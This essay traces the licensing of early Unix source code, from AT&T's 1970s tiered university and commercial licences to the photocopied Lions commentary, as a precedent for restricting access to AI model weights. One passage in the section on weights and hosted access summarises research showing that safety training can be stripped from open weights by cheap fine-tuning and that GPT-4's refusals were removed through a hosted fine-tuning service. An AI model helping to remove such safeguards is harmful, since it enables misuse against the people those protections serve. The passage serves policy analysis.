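# Version 6 Unix source licences as a precedent for restricted access to AI model weights

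## Source code, model weights and tiers of access

Unix is a computer operating system that Ken Thompson, Dennis Ritchie and their colleagues began developing in 1969 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. During the 1970s Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, licensed the source code to universities for a nominal fee of about $150 and to companies for about $20,000. Offering the same thing to different classes of user on different terms is called tiered access. Since 2023 some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have used a similar system, giving a model's trained weights to academic researchers but refusing them to companies or charging companies for them.

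In both cases the owner gives a valuable file to others and relies on them not to pass it on. The AI cases are less than four years old, while early Unix is old enough to show whether such a restriction lasted and what ended it. In 2002 Caldera International, which by then held rights in the code, released Versions 1 to 7 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, according to Spinellis in *A Repository of Unix History and Evolution*. Version 6, released in May 1975, is also called Sixth Edition because Bell Labs numbered its research releases after the edition of the manual.

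### Source code and object code

Programmers write source code in words and symbols that other programmers can read. A compiler translates it into object code, the 0s and 1s that a processor can follow. In a 1983 ruling on copied Apple software, a US appeals court gave the examples of the source instruction "GO TO 40", which sends the computer to line 40 of the program, and the object code string 01101001, which makes an Apple add two numbers and save the result. The computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley reproduce the passage in their study of AI licences, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). The court added that sellers generally distributed programs only as object code.

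Source code is easy to translate into object code, but the reverse is hard because the compiler discards the programmer's comments and most of the names, leaving a long run of elementary steps. A user in the 1970s who had only object code could run a system but could do little when it failed. A programmer with the source could find the faulty line, correct it and recompile the program, instead of having to work backwards from the machine's instructions. A few people could work backwards in this way. *A Research UNIX Reader*, a history by McIlroy, a Bell Labs department head who worked on the system, mentions that Thompson was known for his "creative decompiling of mystery code", which suggests that the skill was unusual even at Bell Labs.

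Moving a system to another make of computer, which programmers call porting, was harder still. Object code consists of instructions for one kind of processor and does not run on a different kind. Source code in a higher-level language is not limited in this way, provided that someone has a compiler for the new machine. Early Unix ran on the PDP-11, a Digital Equipment Corporation minicomputer, but its developers soon rewrote most of it in the language C. Spinellis counts only 768 lines of PDP-11 assembly language among the 7,609 lines of the Version 3 kernel, the core of the system. Steve Johnson of Bell Labs wrote a C compiler that could serve different machines, and he and Ritchie moved Unix to an Interdata computer. McIlroy calls Version 7, of 1979, the first portable edition. Bell Labs used the name 32V for a port of Version 7 to Digital's larger VAX computer, which took about three months.

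A source licence is a contract that lets a named organisation hold and modify a program's source code under stated limits. Such a licence was worth much more than a copy of the running program.

### Model weights and hosted access

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. They determine the model's output for a given input, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA explains in its 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. A weights file might record, for instance, that a matrix in the model's third layer begins with the values 0.1 and 1.2, and so on for billions of entries. The file needs a program to run it, but Henderson and Lemley point out that this program is relatively simple and that users can swap it for another. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power effectively has the model.

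Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on a private or rented machine without sending any data to the developer, and can copy the file and give it away. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples to adjust the weights for a new task or language. Fine-tuning takes far less money and expertise than training a model from scratch.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can use the same technique to remove that training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced models, cites experiments showing how little this takes. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues removed safety training with roughly one hundred examples. Developers also place filters around a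 model to catch harmful questions and answers, but someone who runs the weights on their own hardware can leave the filters out. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have already fine-tuned thousands of openly available text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and the user sends inputs over a network and gets outputs back. The user cannot inspect the weights, copy the model, or keep using it after the developer closes the account. The developer can watch for misuse and fix a fault for all users at once. Some developers let hosted users fine-tune a model through a controlled service, which makes hosted access slightly more like having the weights. Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove the refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4. But the developer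 can withdraw the service, which it cannot do with weights that users have already downloaded.

Weights are as unreadable as object code, but their holder can modify them, which was the main attraction of having the Unix source. A Unix licensee with the source could rebuild the whole system, whereas someone who downloads weights usually gets neither the training data nor the training code. For that reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) prefers the term "open-weight" to "open source" for most public models. Hosted access is more like using a terminal connected to somebody else's Unix machine than holding any licence for the code.

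A developer has several choices between hosted access and full publication. It can give weights only to approved applicants or paying customers (gated weights), or let anyone download them (open weights), with or without limits on use. Meta's Llama models count as open-weight despite their restrictive licence. NTIA also describes staged release, in which the developer widens access gradually and watches for problems before each step. Gated weights most closely resemble the Unix source licence, since in both cases a limited group of outsiders holds the actual files.

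### Contract, secrecy and copyright

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that making a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying one costs next to nothing. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in rented data centres, observes that a competitor with a copy could sell the use of it at negligible extra cost. The research institute RAND called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation in a 2024 report on their security. An owner who wants to share weights with some people and keep them from others can turn to contract, trade secret law and copyright.

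If a licensee breaks the agreement by giving the file to a stranger, the owner can sue the licensee for breach of contract, but not the stranger, who never agreed to it.

The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The protection can apply against a stranger who knows that the information was stolen, but it ends when the information is published. AT&T relied on trade secret law for Unix, and ordinary users understood both the method and its weakness. In *Where's the (c) on unix?*, a message on the Usenet discussion network, Kuenning (1984) noted that the standard contract declared all the source code secret and listed every program and file it covered. Kuenning compared Unix to the recipe for Coca-Cola. If someone printed the recipe in a newspaper, the company could sue that person for enormous damages, but the recipe would no longer be a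 secret.

Strick (1984) doubted that Unix source code could still be called a secret when so many people had signed nondisclosure agreements and some had seen the code without signing anything. Another Usenet message, *UNIX trademark registration*, posted a few days later under the same heading, took AT&T's side. It argued that any number of people may know a secret as long as each has promised to keep it, and that AT&T could survive a leak if it caught the leak quickly. These writers were programmers, not lawyers, but they disagreed about a practical question that applies to every licensed file, which is whether its owner can police a growing number of holders.

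Copyright forbids unauthorised copying by anyone, including people who signed nothing, and it can survive publication. AT&T nevertheless made little use of it for Unix, a widely distributed program, because publishing a work conflicts with keeping it secret. Until 1989, published copies were expected to carry a copyright notice under US law, so lawyers in the 1970s feared that including one would amount to admitting publication. Tech Monitor, reporting on the later lawsuit over Berkeley's version of Unix, explained that an early copy of 32V may have carried a notice, and that the owner's side removed it because it implied general circulation and would compromise its trade secrecy. The court then refused an injunction, finding no valid copyright in 32V. Registration carried a similar risk because deposited copies were open to public inspection. The U.S. Copyright Office recorded in the 1980s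 that some owners feared for their trade secrets for this reason, though no court had ruled on the point.

AI developers may not have this choice at all. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are probably outside copyright. US copyright requires a human author, and the training process, not a person, sets the individual numbers. Copyright also excludes methods and processes, and weights are arguably one. Henderson and Lemley consider a serious objection, which is that someone who downloads weights copies the whole file exactly, and courts protect object code against exact copying even though no one can read it. They reply that object code derives from source code that a person wrote, whereas weights do not. The reply is plausible, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) still found no settled precedent. If Henderson and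 Lemley are right, a developer whose weights leak has a claim against whoever broke the agreement but little recourse against anyone else.

### Leak, independent rebuild and owner release

Restrictions on a file can end, or stop mattering, by three routes.

A leak occurs when protected files reach someone the owner has not permitted to hold them. For example, a university might lend its licensed tape to an unlicensed college, where a student copies it for friends.

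In an independent rebuild, outsiders make a substitute without using the protected files. For example, a small company might read the public manual of an expensive program and write its own program that accepts the same commands.

In an owner release, the rights holder decides to widen access. For example, a firm might stop selling a ten-year-old program and post the source for anyone to download.

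Unix went through all of these. Spinellis mentions the photocopied commentary on the Version 6 kernel that circulated for two decades, the University of California's replacement of AT&T code with its own, and Caldera's 2002 release.

After a leak, the owner loses control of the file, usually permanently. Websites can take down copies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone else has stored. After a rebuild, the original file may remain completely secret, but it loses value because people no longer need it. Of the three routes, only release by the owner gives users clear legal permission, and it may come late, when leaks or substitutes have left little to protect.

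Some cases fall between these routes. Programmers who have read licensed source may carry over more of it than they realise when they write a replacement, and AT&T's side accused Berkeley of this. The difficult case for models is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Researchers have shown that this can be done "with some ease", as Henderson and Lemley put it. Distillation belongs with independent rebuilds because no weights are transferred. But the new model depends on the old one much more directly than a rewritten program depends on a manual, and many developers' terms forbid distillation.

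### Four questions for each case

The Unix and AI cases differ in scale, period and law, and comparing them requires the same facts about each:

- Who received the files, and on what terms?
- What got out, and how fast?
- What did the owner do about it?
- What did the owner later open, and why?

The terms show what the owner was trying to prevent. A university officer who signs a contract makes a more serious commitment than a student who fills in a web form. How soon a leak happens matters because files lose value at different rates. A leak in the first week may defeat the purpose of the restriction, while a leak after ten years may do the owner little harm.

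Evidence about leaks is likely to be the weakest, because two laboratories that quietly share a tape or a disk leave no public record. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that even the spread of openly released weights is difficult to track. The absence of a known leak is therefore only modest evidence that a restriction held. An owner's stated reasons for releasing a file also need checking, since a company may describe a release as generous when it could no longer sell the file. It helps to check what the file was still worth when it was released, and whether outsiders already had it or something as good.

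## The Unix source licences of 1973 to 1978

When universities began asking for copies of Unix in the early 1970s, AT&T was a regulated telephone monopoly with no software business. It also had to obey a 1956 antitrust settlement, and people involved in early Unix disagree about how far that settlement explains the licences.

### The 1956 consent decree

The US Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric but agreed to stay within telecommunications and to license its patents to "all interested parties". It set up an office called Patent Licensing, which later handled Unix licences too.

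Many histories attribute the Unix licences to the decree. Some say it stopped AT&T from selling software, so the company licensed Unix to universities for a nominal fee instead. *why att licensed unix to universities* (Cook, 2010) quotes this explanation from a programming textbook, *The Linux Programming Interface*. Clement Cole, who first used Unix as a student at Carnegie Mellon University in the mid-1970s, makes a stronger claim. In *UNIX*, he argues that the law required AT&T to license the system to everyone who asked, and he compares the result to what programmers now call open source.

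Otis Wilson, who managed software sales and marketing at AT&T and helped design its licences, rejected both claims. In *The Business Evolution of the Unix System* (1985), he wrote that the decree did not address software, which was "virtually unknown" in 1956. By his account, AT&T was neither specifically obliged to license its programs nor barred from the software business.

Universities had been requesting AT&T software since 1967, before Unix existed. The company wanted to oblige them, partly because its ties with universities helped it to recruit. But nobody was sure whether the decree required software licences, forbade them or did neither. Getting a definite answer would have meant reopening the matter with the Justice Department, which few people at AT&T wanted to do. The company decided to license software through the procedures the decree had already established, and to announce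 repeatedly that it did not intend to make software a business. Wilson recalled the policy as a slogan: "As is, no support, payment in advance!"

Wilson knew the licensing operation from the inside but was not a neutral witness. By 1985 AT&T had been selling Unix with training and support for two years, and Wilson, as its sales manager, had some reason to maintain that the company had always been free to do so. Still, Wilson's account fits the other evidence better than the stronger claim does. The duty Cole quotes from the decree concerns patents, but Unix licensees wanted source code, which AT&T treated as a secret. A duty to license patents does not obviously oblige a company to hand over secret code.

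The milder claim is harder to dismiss, because AT&T's lawyers seem to have acted as if it were true. *PWB 1.0 Distro and Licensing Timeframe* (Gray, 2023), a message to the Unix Heritage Society mailing list, quotes Cole's recollection that the legal team thought it could license Unix but could not "sell" it. That is compatible with Wilson's account, in which the lawyers worried about what the decree might mean and wrote cautious contracts.

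The disagreement affects how much the Unix case can show about other owners. If the law compelled AT&T to share its code, the licences would be little evidence of what a company does when it has a choice. If Wilson was right, AT&T chose to share the code and chose most of the terms, but with a legal worry that AI developers do not have.

### What the university contract allowed

According to Wilson, a handful of universities were asking for Unix by 1972. Bell Labs' patent attorneys sent them the software royalty-free under simple letter agreements. Within a few months, the requests had become such a burden that Patent Licensing took over the work.

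Other evidence suggests a slightly later start. Pirzada's doctoral thesis at Imperial College London, *A Statistical Examination of The Evolution of the UNIX System* (1988), dates the first educational licence to October 1973 and names Columbia University as the recipient. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem followed in February 1974 and Queen Mary College in London in May, according to the passage that Gray (2023) quotes in a second message of the same thread.

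"Licence" may be too formal a word for the earliest of these agreements. Gray's *Trade Secrets and Copyrights* (2025) compares Pirzada's dates with a passage from *Life with Unix*, in which Don Libes and Sandy Ressler wrote that universities receiving Version 4 signed promises not to disclose the source code but that "no licenses were in use at this point". Those promises could well be Wilson's letter agreements. But Libes and Ressler cannot be right about every recipient of Version 4, because the surviving contract of the University of California, Berkeley, took effect on 1 December 1973, and a graduate student installed Version 4 there the following month.

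The Berkeley contract cost the university nothing except the tape. Berkeley had to send Western Electric two reels, which Western Electric returned with the software recorded on them. The first reel was for the object code of the core system, the source code and the user's manual, and the second was for the object code of the supporting programs. The package also included printed manuals for the system, its text formatter, its assembler and the language C. The contract contradicts the Wikipedia claim to which Gray was replying, that the University of Illinois bought the first source licence in 1975, because Berkeley had the right to the source more than a year earlier.

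A year after Berkeley, the Catholic University of Nijmegen in the Netherlands signed a slightly revised contract for the same components, effective in December 1974. This time Western Electric charged $150. Dennis Ritchie wrote in *Old licenses and prices*, a 2003 Bell Labs web page, that other educational users of the period probably signed the same contract.

Clause 2.01 of the Nijmegen contract granted use of the software "for educational and academic purposes only". This restricted what the university could do with Unix, as well as what kind of institution could use it. A professor could use the system for research or a course, but the clause gave the university no right to run a paid computing service on it.

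Clause 4.05 barred the university from disclosing the software, "or methods and concepts utilized therein", to anyone except employees and students who needed it for the permitted purposes. Ritchie read the clause as letting anyone at the university use the system as long as nobody disclosed it outside. A lecturer could show the source code to a class, and Ritchie believed this allowed John Lions to teach from it in Australia before AT&T tightened the terms for Version 7.

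The words "methods and concepts" caused more trouble, and Ritchie had heard that they made some university lawyers uneasy. He called the restriction "a bit peculiar", since he and Thompson had already published the concepts in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, in July 1974. The Nijmegen contract took effect five months later. Read literally, it barred a Nijmegen lecturer from explaining to a visitor how Unix organised its files, even though the published article had already explained it.

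From the start, therefore, AT&T had a much stronger claim to secrecy for the Unix source code than for the ideas behind it. The company had not published the code and could plausibly call it a trade secret, but its own researchers were describing the ideas in print. Outsiders could learn from the published work how Unix was designed without signing anything, and anyone who wanted to write a substitute could begin there.

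Western Electric kept adjusting the wording of its university licence form. Codes on the surviving copies show at least five revisions between December 1973 and December 1976, but the basic arrangement changed little. According to Wilson, licensing policies and prices stayed mostly consistent from 1974 to 1978, even though AT&T released several versions of the system.

### Licensed machines and exchange between licensees

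A Unix licence covered particular computers. The Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium signed one for Version 6 in September 1977, for $190. The university's *ATT Unix licence* describes the terms. Leuven had no PDP-11 of its own, so the licence allowed it to run the system on one PDP-11/45 belonging to another university, the Université Catholique de Louvain. Leuven later had the licence extended to its own machines and to newer versions of Unix.

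Commercial licensees paid for each machine, with a lower price after the first. The amounts come from memory and differ. Gray quotes Cole as recalling a fee of about $15,000 for the first processor and $3,000 for the next ones, though Cole added that this might be wrong. *Some Berkeley Unix history*, a message on an internet history mailing list, gives $20,000 to $25,000 for the first and $7,000 to $10,000 for each additional one. The additional machines could also hold the source code, but an appendix to the licence had to name them.

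These rules made it possible in principle to locate every legal copy, but in practice AT&T relied on the licensees to keep track. Archibald (2025) notes in *Send me your UNIX license agreements!* that Bell Labs did not record the dates of licences, so historians have to work them out from universities' copies of the agreements.

Licensees also had a strong reason to share code. AT&T offered no support, and Digital, which made the PDP-11, had its own operating systems to sell and did not want to help customers who preferred someone else's. A university with a faulty disk driver had to fix it or find another university that already had. The installation notes for Version 6 gave the address of Melvin Ferentz, a physics professor at Brooklyn College who kept a mailing list of users and published a newsletter called *UNIX News*.

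Cole understood the licence to let holders share the software with each other. Sites checked for a licence without involving AT&T. Before two sites exchanged code, one would send the other a photocopy of the signature page of its AT&T contract. Carnegie Mellon kept a file of these pages from MIT, Berkeley, Harvard, Purdue and other places. Once the page was in the file, code moved between the sites "quite easily and without restrictions".

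Universities differed in how they controlled access to the source. Carnegie Mellon made students who needed it sign a one-page agreement acknowledging that the source was AT&T's property and promising to guard it. Cole had not heard of any other school doing this, and had the impression that MIT and Purdue gave access to anyone with a reason to need it.

Some licensees were more careful about sharing the code. The University of Wollongong in Australia moved Version 6 to an Interdata computer in 1977, and got Western Electric's permission before sending its version to the University of Illinois in January 1978 and to the University of Melbourne that March. Both practices kept the code among people who had signed, as long as everybody checked. But by the mid-1970s, restricting access to the source depended on office files at dozens of universities and on what each university told its students.

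### Was Version 6 the first commercial release?

In an exchange reproduced in Cole (2019), *Western Electric "Research Unix" License Contacts*, a correspondent pointed out that older documents seem to contradict an October 1983 article in *BYTE* magazine. The article described Version 6 as the first Unix sold to commercial firms and gave prices of $20,000 for a company and $200 for an educational institution. It is the best-known support for the common account that AT&T licensed Version 5 only to educational institutions and Version 6 to companies as well. If that account were right, AT&T would have had one class of outside user until May 1975 and two classes afterwards.

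One of those documents is *Network UNIX* (Holmgren, 1975), a University of Illinois technical note dated 18 March 1975. It describes software that connected Unix to the ARPA network, the forerunner of the internet, and refers readers to the Version 5 manual. Holmgren offered the software free to others on the network, but said they would have to contact Bell Laboratories for a licence to Unix itself. Holmgren wrote that Bell's policy "in the past" had been to charge universities $150 and, "unfortunately", to charge "nonuniversity" institutions $20,000.

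The copy of the note carries a second date, 14 May 1975, and the correspondent wondered whether someone had added the price between the two dates, when Version 6 was about to appear. This is unlikely to matter, because the commercial price was in print about two months before the date on the Version 6 manual. Gray found that Bill Mayhew of the Boston Children's Museum, one of the first users outside AT&T, had mentioned a $20,000 price for commercial use in the March 1975 issue of the magazine *People's Computer Company*.

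AT&T had probably signed its first commercial licence well before that. Pirzada names the RAND Corporation as the first commercial licensee, in July 1974, one month after the date of Version 5 and ten months before that of Version 6. Cole also remembered RAND as the first. In Cole's account, people who had used Unix at Harvard moved to RAND in California and wanted to keep using it, but the research licence did not cover RAND, so AT&T's lawyers wrote a special one. Cole thought this licence was for Version 5 but was not certain. Pirzada's date would confirm it, since Version 6 did not yet exist.

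The case for RAND is incomplete because nobody seems to have produced the contract. The four licences from before 1978 in Archibald's collection all belong to universities. Bell Labs kept no record of dates that could confirm Pirzada's, and the thesis may use the word "licence" loosely. But Wilson independently wrote that AT&T received its first commercial requests in 1974, when it had no commercial prices. That fits a one-off deal with RAND in the summer, followed by a standard price that outsiders could quote by the next spring.

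*BYTE* may have slightly garbled something true. Cole recalled that AT&T turned the special RAND licence into a more formal commercial licence around the time of Version 6, when a few other companies had begun to ask. Version 6 was also the first version to spread widely outside Bell Labs, so most companies that bought a licence in the 1970s would have received it. A journalist asking around in 1983 could easily have heard that it was the first version companies could buy.

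The documents suggest that AT&T had two tiers of licence, based on the type of user, and that both existed before Version 6. The contracts do not seem to have depended much on the edition of the software. Ritchie had to infer from the date that the Nijmegen licence was probably for Version 5, and he thought it quite possible that Western Electric had delivered Version 6 under it.

"Commercial" is also a slightly misleading name for the upper tier, which included RAND, a non-profit research institute. Holmgren's word, "nonuniversity", is more accurate, but a university also needed the more expensive licence if it wanted to use Unix for more than teaching and research. In *Thoughts on UNIX Licensing vs UNIX Technology*, Cole (2018) recalls going on strike with a colleague, Dan Klein, to force Carnegie Mellon to buy one. It did so in 1978, and Cole believes it was the first university to do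 so. By 1984 AT&T's price list had a separate charge of about $16,000 for universities that ran their administration on Unix.

Companies paid a higher fee for the same product. According to Cole, the commercial contract was basically the academic one with the right of commercial use added. Both tiers got the source code without support.

### How AT&T set the commercial price

When the first commercial requests arrived in 1974, AT&T had little idea what to charge. University fees did not cover the cost of the licensing work, and most people involved agreed that commercial licences would help pay for it. Wilson recorded three opinions about the price.

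Many people wanted to set the licence price abnormally high to discourage widespread use. A few licences at such a price would more than cover the expenses, and the company could otherwise go on ignoring software. Others, including the developers of Unix, wanted an artificially low price to encourage people to use the system and experiment with it. A third group argued for a price in line with competing systems, with a discount for the lack of support.

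AT&T based the price on the market. Wilson thought this decision had a profound influence because it showed for the first time that the company had a real business interest in Unix. It also brought in users who considered themselves customers, whatever AT&T told them, and who asked for more features and the right to sublicense.

The commercial fee of $20,000 was about 133 times the university fee of $150, or 100 times at the prices *BYTE* gave. US consumer prices have risen roughly sixfold since 1975, so the fees would be about $120,000 and $900 in 2026 money. The difference between the two fees may explain why AT&T thought a small number of companies could support the whole operation.

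For a company that was already buying a computer, the fee was large but manageable. Cole says a PDP-11 suitable for Unix cost $50,000 to $150,000 in 1977, including disks and tapes, so the licence would have added 13 to 40 per cent. Gray quotes Cole giving a higher price for the machine, $150,000 to $200,000, and saying that people regarded a licence at a tenth of that as "fair and reasonable". Elsewhere Cole remembers the early commercial fees as only "a few thousand dollars" and a small hurdle. The two publications from spring 1975 are better evidence for the amount, but Cole's impression that the fee did not deter serious buyers is plausible.

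Holmgren's group asked Bell about a single licence for the whole ARPA network, and Bell replied that it was open to suggestions. Holmgren hoped the fee might be lower if enough people were interested.

The higher tier was therefore mainly a way of charging for Unix. AT&T had considered setting a price that would keep most companies out but decided against it. A company that paid and signed the secrecy terms could normally get the same files as a university.

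### Licence numbers and the first resale deals

No reliable count of the early licences exists. Cole estimates that AT&T had granted between 50 and 100 by the time it released Version 6, and says that the number then grew quickly. *People's Computer Company* reported more than 70 installations in March 1975, but that figure included AT&T's own machines, and a single licensee could have several installations. If both figures are roughly right, the number of outside licensees in the spring of 1975 was probably closer to 50 than to 100. Cole says that Unix had by then become the most widely licensed item that Patent Licensing had ever handled.

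Ordinary licensees could use and modify the source, but they could not sell Unix to anyone else. During the Version 6 period AT&T began to make exceptions through individually negotiated contracts. By June 1977 Interactive Systems Corporation had a licence from Bell Labs to market systems based on Unix. Its product, IS/1, was an enhanced Version 6 for office work.

The details of the other early deal, with Wollongong, are less clear. Cole was unsure whether Interactive or Wollongong came first, and had heard that Wollongong negotiated some terms that nobody else had. He thought Al Arms, the AT&T lawyer who handled the early licences, was probably the only person who would know for certain. Gray points out that the Wollongong Group, a California company that sold the Australian version, did not exist until 1980, which suggests that any special Version 6 licence belonged to the University of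 Wollongong.

Whatever the terms were, the university distributed its version widely. Juris Reinfelds, the professor who supervised the work, wrote that by 1980 the university had shipped about thirty systems "to all parts of the world".

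## Unauthorised copies of Version 6: the Lions commentary and the bug-fix tape

John Lions taught operating systems at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. In 1976 and 1977 he printed two books for his students, one containing the source code of the Version 6 kernel and the other a commentary explaining it. Western Electric let licence holders have the books, but programmers photocopied them for nearly twenty years, and some copies reached people with no licence. In the same period, a tape of corrections to Version 6 left Bell Labs without the approval of AT&T's lawyers. In both cases the copies came from people AT&T had trusted with the code.

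### How Lions came to print the source

Lions asked for Unix after reading Ritchie and Thompson's 1974 article. The university signed a licence, paid $110 Australian and received Version 5 that December, as Hauben recounts in *On the Early History and Impact of Unix*. Lions described the course that followed in a 1994 interview, which Hauben (1998) reposted in *John Lions*. In 1975 a tutor, Ian Johnstone, suggested printing a few kernel files and asking the students questions about them. The students could not answer from such a small part of the program. They came back with their own questions, many of which their teachers could not answer, and told Lions it should be "all or nothing".

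Lions gave his students nearly all of the kernel source. The source volume first appeared in July 1976, and he finished revising his notes in May 1977. The preface to *A Commentary on the Sixth Edition UNIX Operating System* (Lions, 1977) explains why Unix suited a course. A common rule of thumb held that one person could understand and maintain a program of about 1,000 lines. Most operating systems were ten or a hundred times longer, or else did very little. The Version 6 kernel, set up for a small machine, had fewer than 9,000 lines.

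The source volume contained the code for one model of PDP-11 with disk drives, a printer, a paper-tape machine and a terminal. Lions rearranged the files into five sections, numbered the lines and added an index of where each name appeared. The commentary opens with chapters on the PDP-11 and on reading C. It then works through the kernel procedure by procedure, referring to the source by line number, so a reader needed both books.

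On the first page, Lions restricted circulation to "holders of a license for the UNIX Software System from Western Electric". He prohibited all other circulation or reproduction and added a copyright line in his own name. According to the preface, he could not publish the notes in the usual way because they dealt with Western Electric's proprietary material.

Western Electric seems to have accepted this arrangement. According to Salus's history of free software, *The Daemon, the GNU and the Penguin* (2005), the company gave Lions permission to print both volumes for teaching, which fits Ritchie's reading of the university contract. Publishers Weekly's *Pirates of Open Source* (1999) says instead that Western Electric moved to suppress even educational uses like Lions's. The magazine got the story from the publisher of the 1996 edition, who was promoting the book. That account fits the early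 years badly, because Bell Labs asked for Lions's agreement before taking over distribution and invited him for a sabbatical in 1978. AT&T restricted classroom use later, with Version 7.

### The authorised copies

Ferentz's newsletter, *UNIX News*, announced the books to licensees in March 1977, at $17.70 Australian including airmail, then less than US$20. Ferentz added that Thompson had seen the first version and reported "that it is a good job". Thompson had apparently used it himself. Two people at Berkeley told Reed (2015), who was researching a book on Berkeley's version of Unix, that Thompson had Lions's annotated code in their code-reading sessions. Thompson was a visiting professor there until the summer of 1976, so he must have had an early draft.

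Lions sent more than 200 copies to Bell Labs. One night McIlroy telephoned to say that Bell Labs wanted to take over distribution, and Lions agreed. "It saved me much work," he said in the 1994 interview. Lions thought the call came in 1978 but was not sure. Gray (2024), in *Lions book reprint by Bell Labs*, notes that Lions mentioned the change in the March 1978 issue of the users' newsletter, so McIlroy must have called by then.

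Bell Labs reproduced the books and controlled them more tightly than Lions had. Lions believed that each new licensee received one copy and could make more "under specified conditions". A Usenet user signing as ber (1981) called the agreement "VERY restrictive" in *Lion's Book*. Each licensed site could get one set, and as far as ber knew, nobody could copy any part of it or show it to a non-licensee. Even Bell Labs employees needed a director's approval. Each employee's copy carried a serial number and the employee's name, and the employee had to return it on demand.

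A title page reproduced in the 1996 edition supports this account. Dan C. (2019) noticed that it is marked "COPY NO. 050B", with a space for a name and an office to which the holder should return the copy. Hume (2020), who had been a teaching assistant on Lions's course, remembered "the fuss at the Labs" when Bell Labs began printing what he called high security copies. Some staff still got the books easily. Berkley Tague of the Unix Support Group, which supplied Unix inside AT&T, told Hauben that every new member of the group received a copy. The group kept using the books after Version 7 came out because the basic design was clearer in them than in the larger system.

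Salus writes that the volumes were no longer available by 1978, but that can be true only of the copies Lions sold himself. Ber described the Bell Labs set as obtainable in 1981. According to an older version of the *Lions Book* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, readers could still get a reprint by sending a copy of a Version 6 licence to "the right person at Bellcore". Bellcore was a research company created in the break-up of AT&T in 1984, so people could probably still get the book legally for at least six years after McIlroy's call, though few could do so without a source licence.

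### Photocopies and samizdat

Each time someone photocopies a photocopy, the text gets a little harder to read. Programmers called each step a generation, and a copy many steps from the original "nth-generation".

Clem Cole (2020) had an nth-generation copy of the Lions commentary in the summer or autumn of 1979, a little over two years after Lions finished it. He had brought the copy from Carnegie Mellon to Tektronix, an electronics company in Oregon. Tektronix wanted a legitimate copy, but someone at AT&T refused the order. The official books arrived after Cole telephoned the right person, probably the lawyer Al Arms, and restarted the paperwork. Cole "immediately" made more copies for three or four colleagues.

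This is one person's memory after forty years, but it shows two ordinary ways the books spread. Programmers took copies when they changed jobs, and sites with several programmers made copies because one official set was not enough. A rule against copying was hard to enforce in an office with a photocopier. In *Review of Lions' Commentary*, Akkerhuis (1997) recalls receiving the books from his boss in the Netherlands in early 1978 and understanding that they were never supposed to leave the building. When Lions spoke at a European Unix conference in Cambridge in 1984, Akkerhuis saw long queues of people who wanted Lions to sign their illegal copies.

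Other owners have also described their copies openly. Fair (1997) reports in *Lion's Commentary on UNIX 6th Edition* having a first- or second-generation photocopy from 1981, and buying the legal edition "the moment I saw it". Salus, a former executive director of the Unix users' association USENIX, admits to owning an nth-generation photocopy as well as originals that Lions had inscribed to him.

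In February 1990 Al Donaldson told a Usenet group that a print shop had refused to copy his borrowed nth-generation copy of the commentary because of Lions's copyright line. He asked whether anyone sold a legal version. Reid (1990), in *Lions commentary*, replied that nobody did, and that owning an illicit copy was probably enough to "set an army of AT&T lawyers on you". Reid may have been half joking. None of the owners quoted here mentions legal trouble over a photocopy.

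Programmers called this copying "samizdat". The Jargon File's *Lions Book* entry records that the book "spread by samizdat to a good many of the early Unix hackers", using "hackers" in its older sense of enthusiastic programmers. Samizdat, Russian for "self-publishing", was the Soviet practice of secretly retyping banned writing and passing it from reader to reader. Unix programmers used a similar method but did not risk prison, as Soviet readers did. They wanted the book because, according to the entry, it was for years the only detailed documentation of the kernel available outside Bell Labs.

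Greg Rose, who had studied under Lions, told Salus that AT&T's attempts to stifle something in Unix often had the opposite effect. Salus later applies this to the commentary, writing that suppressing it "led to wholesale Xeroxing". Suppression probably explains some of the copying, since people like Donaldson could have bought the book if it had been on general sale. But Cole had his photocopy before AT&T refused his order, and some programmers would surely have copied the book even without AT&T's limits, because it had to come from Sydney by airmail.

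### The commentary goes online

The commentary reached the internet in May 1994, when someone calling himself Leo posted it to the Usenet group alt.folklore.computers under the title "Leo's notes". The posting came in seven parts, encoded as text so that Usenet could carry them. Lehey (2004) recalled in *Lions book* that, "strangely, not many people got it". Lehey kept a copy dated 19 May 1994 and later put the text on a website in several formats.

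Leo was Warren Toomey, an Australian who later became one of the main archivists of early Unix. In a 2004 mailing-list message, Toomey admitted this through heavy hints and regretted never having told Lions, who "would probably have commended the act". Lehey (2019), in *Paper discussing Unix boot process?*, adds that Toomey had scanned the pages, which explains why the text contains errors typical of scanning.

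Toomey posted only the commentary, without the source volume. Ritchie (2004) compared the online text with his printed copies and found it accurate. A reader with no access to Version 6 could learn how the kernel worked but could not compile it. The posting still spread the commentary much more widely than a photocopy could, because anyone on Usenet could download it and every copy was as clear as the first. By then Version 6 was nineteen years old, and the book was legally published two years later.

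### How many copies existed

Salus calls the books "the most copied work in computing". The publisher of the 1996 edition told Publishers Weekly that they had become the most pirated book in history. Neither gives a count, and the publisher was selling the book, so these claims are folklore.

The authorised copies numbered at least in the hundreds. Lions sent more than 200 to Bell Labs and sold others directly to licensees. He also had the commentary reprinted several times, since a former student owned a copy marked "fourth printing" (nicku, 2003, *The Lions book*). Lions reports more than 150 Unix installations at the end of 1976, so Bell Labs could have supplied all of them from his shipment.

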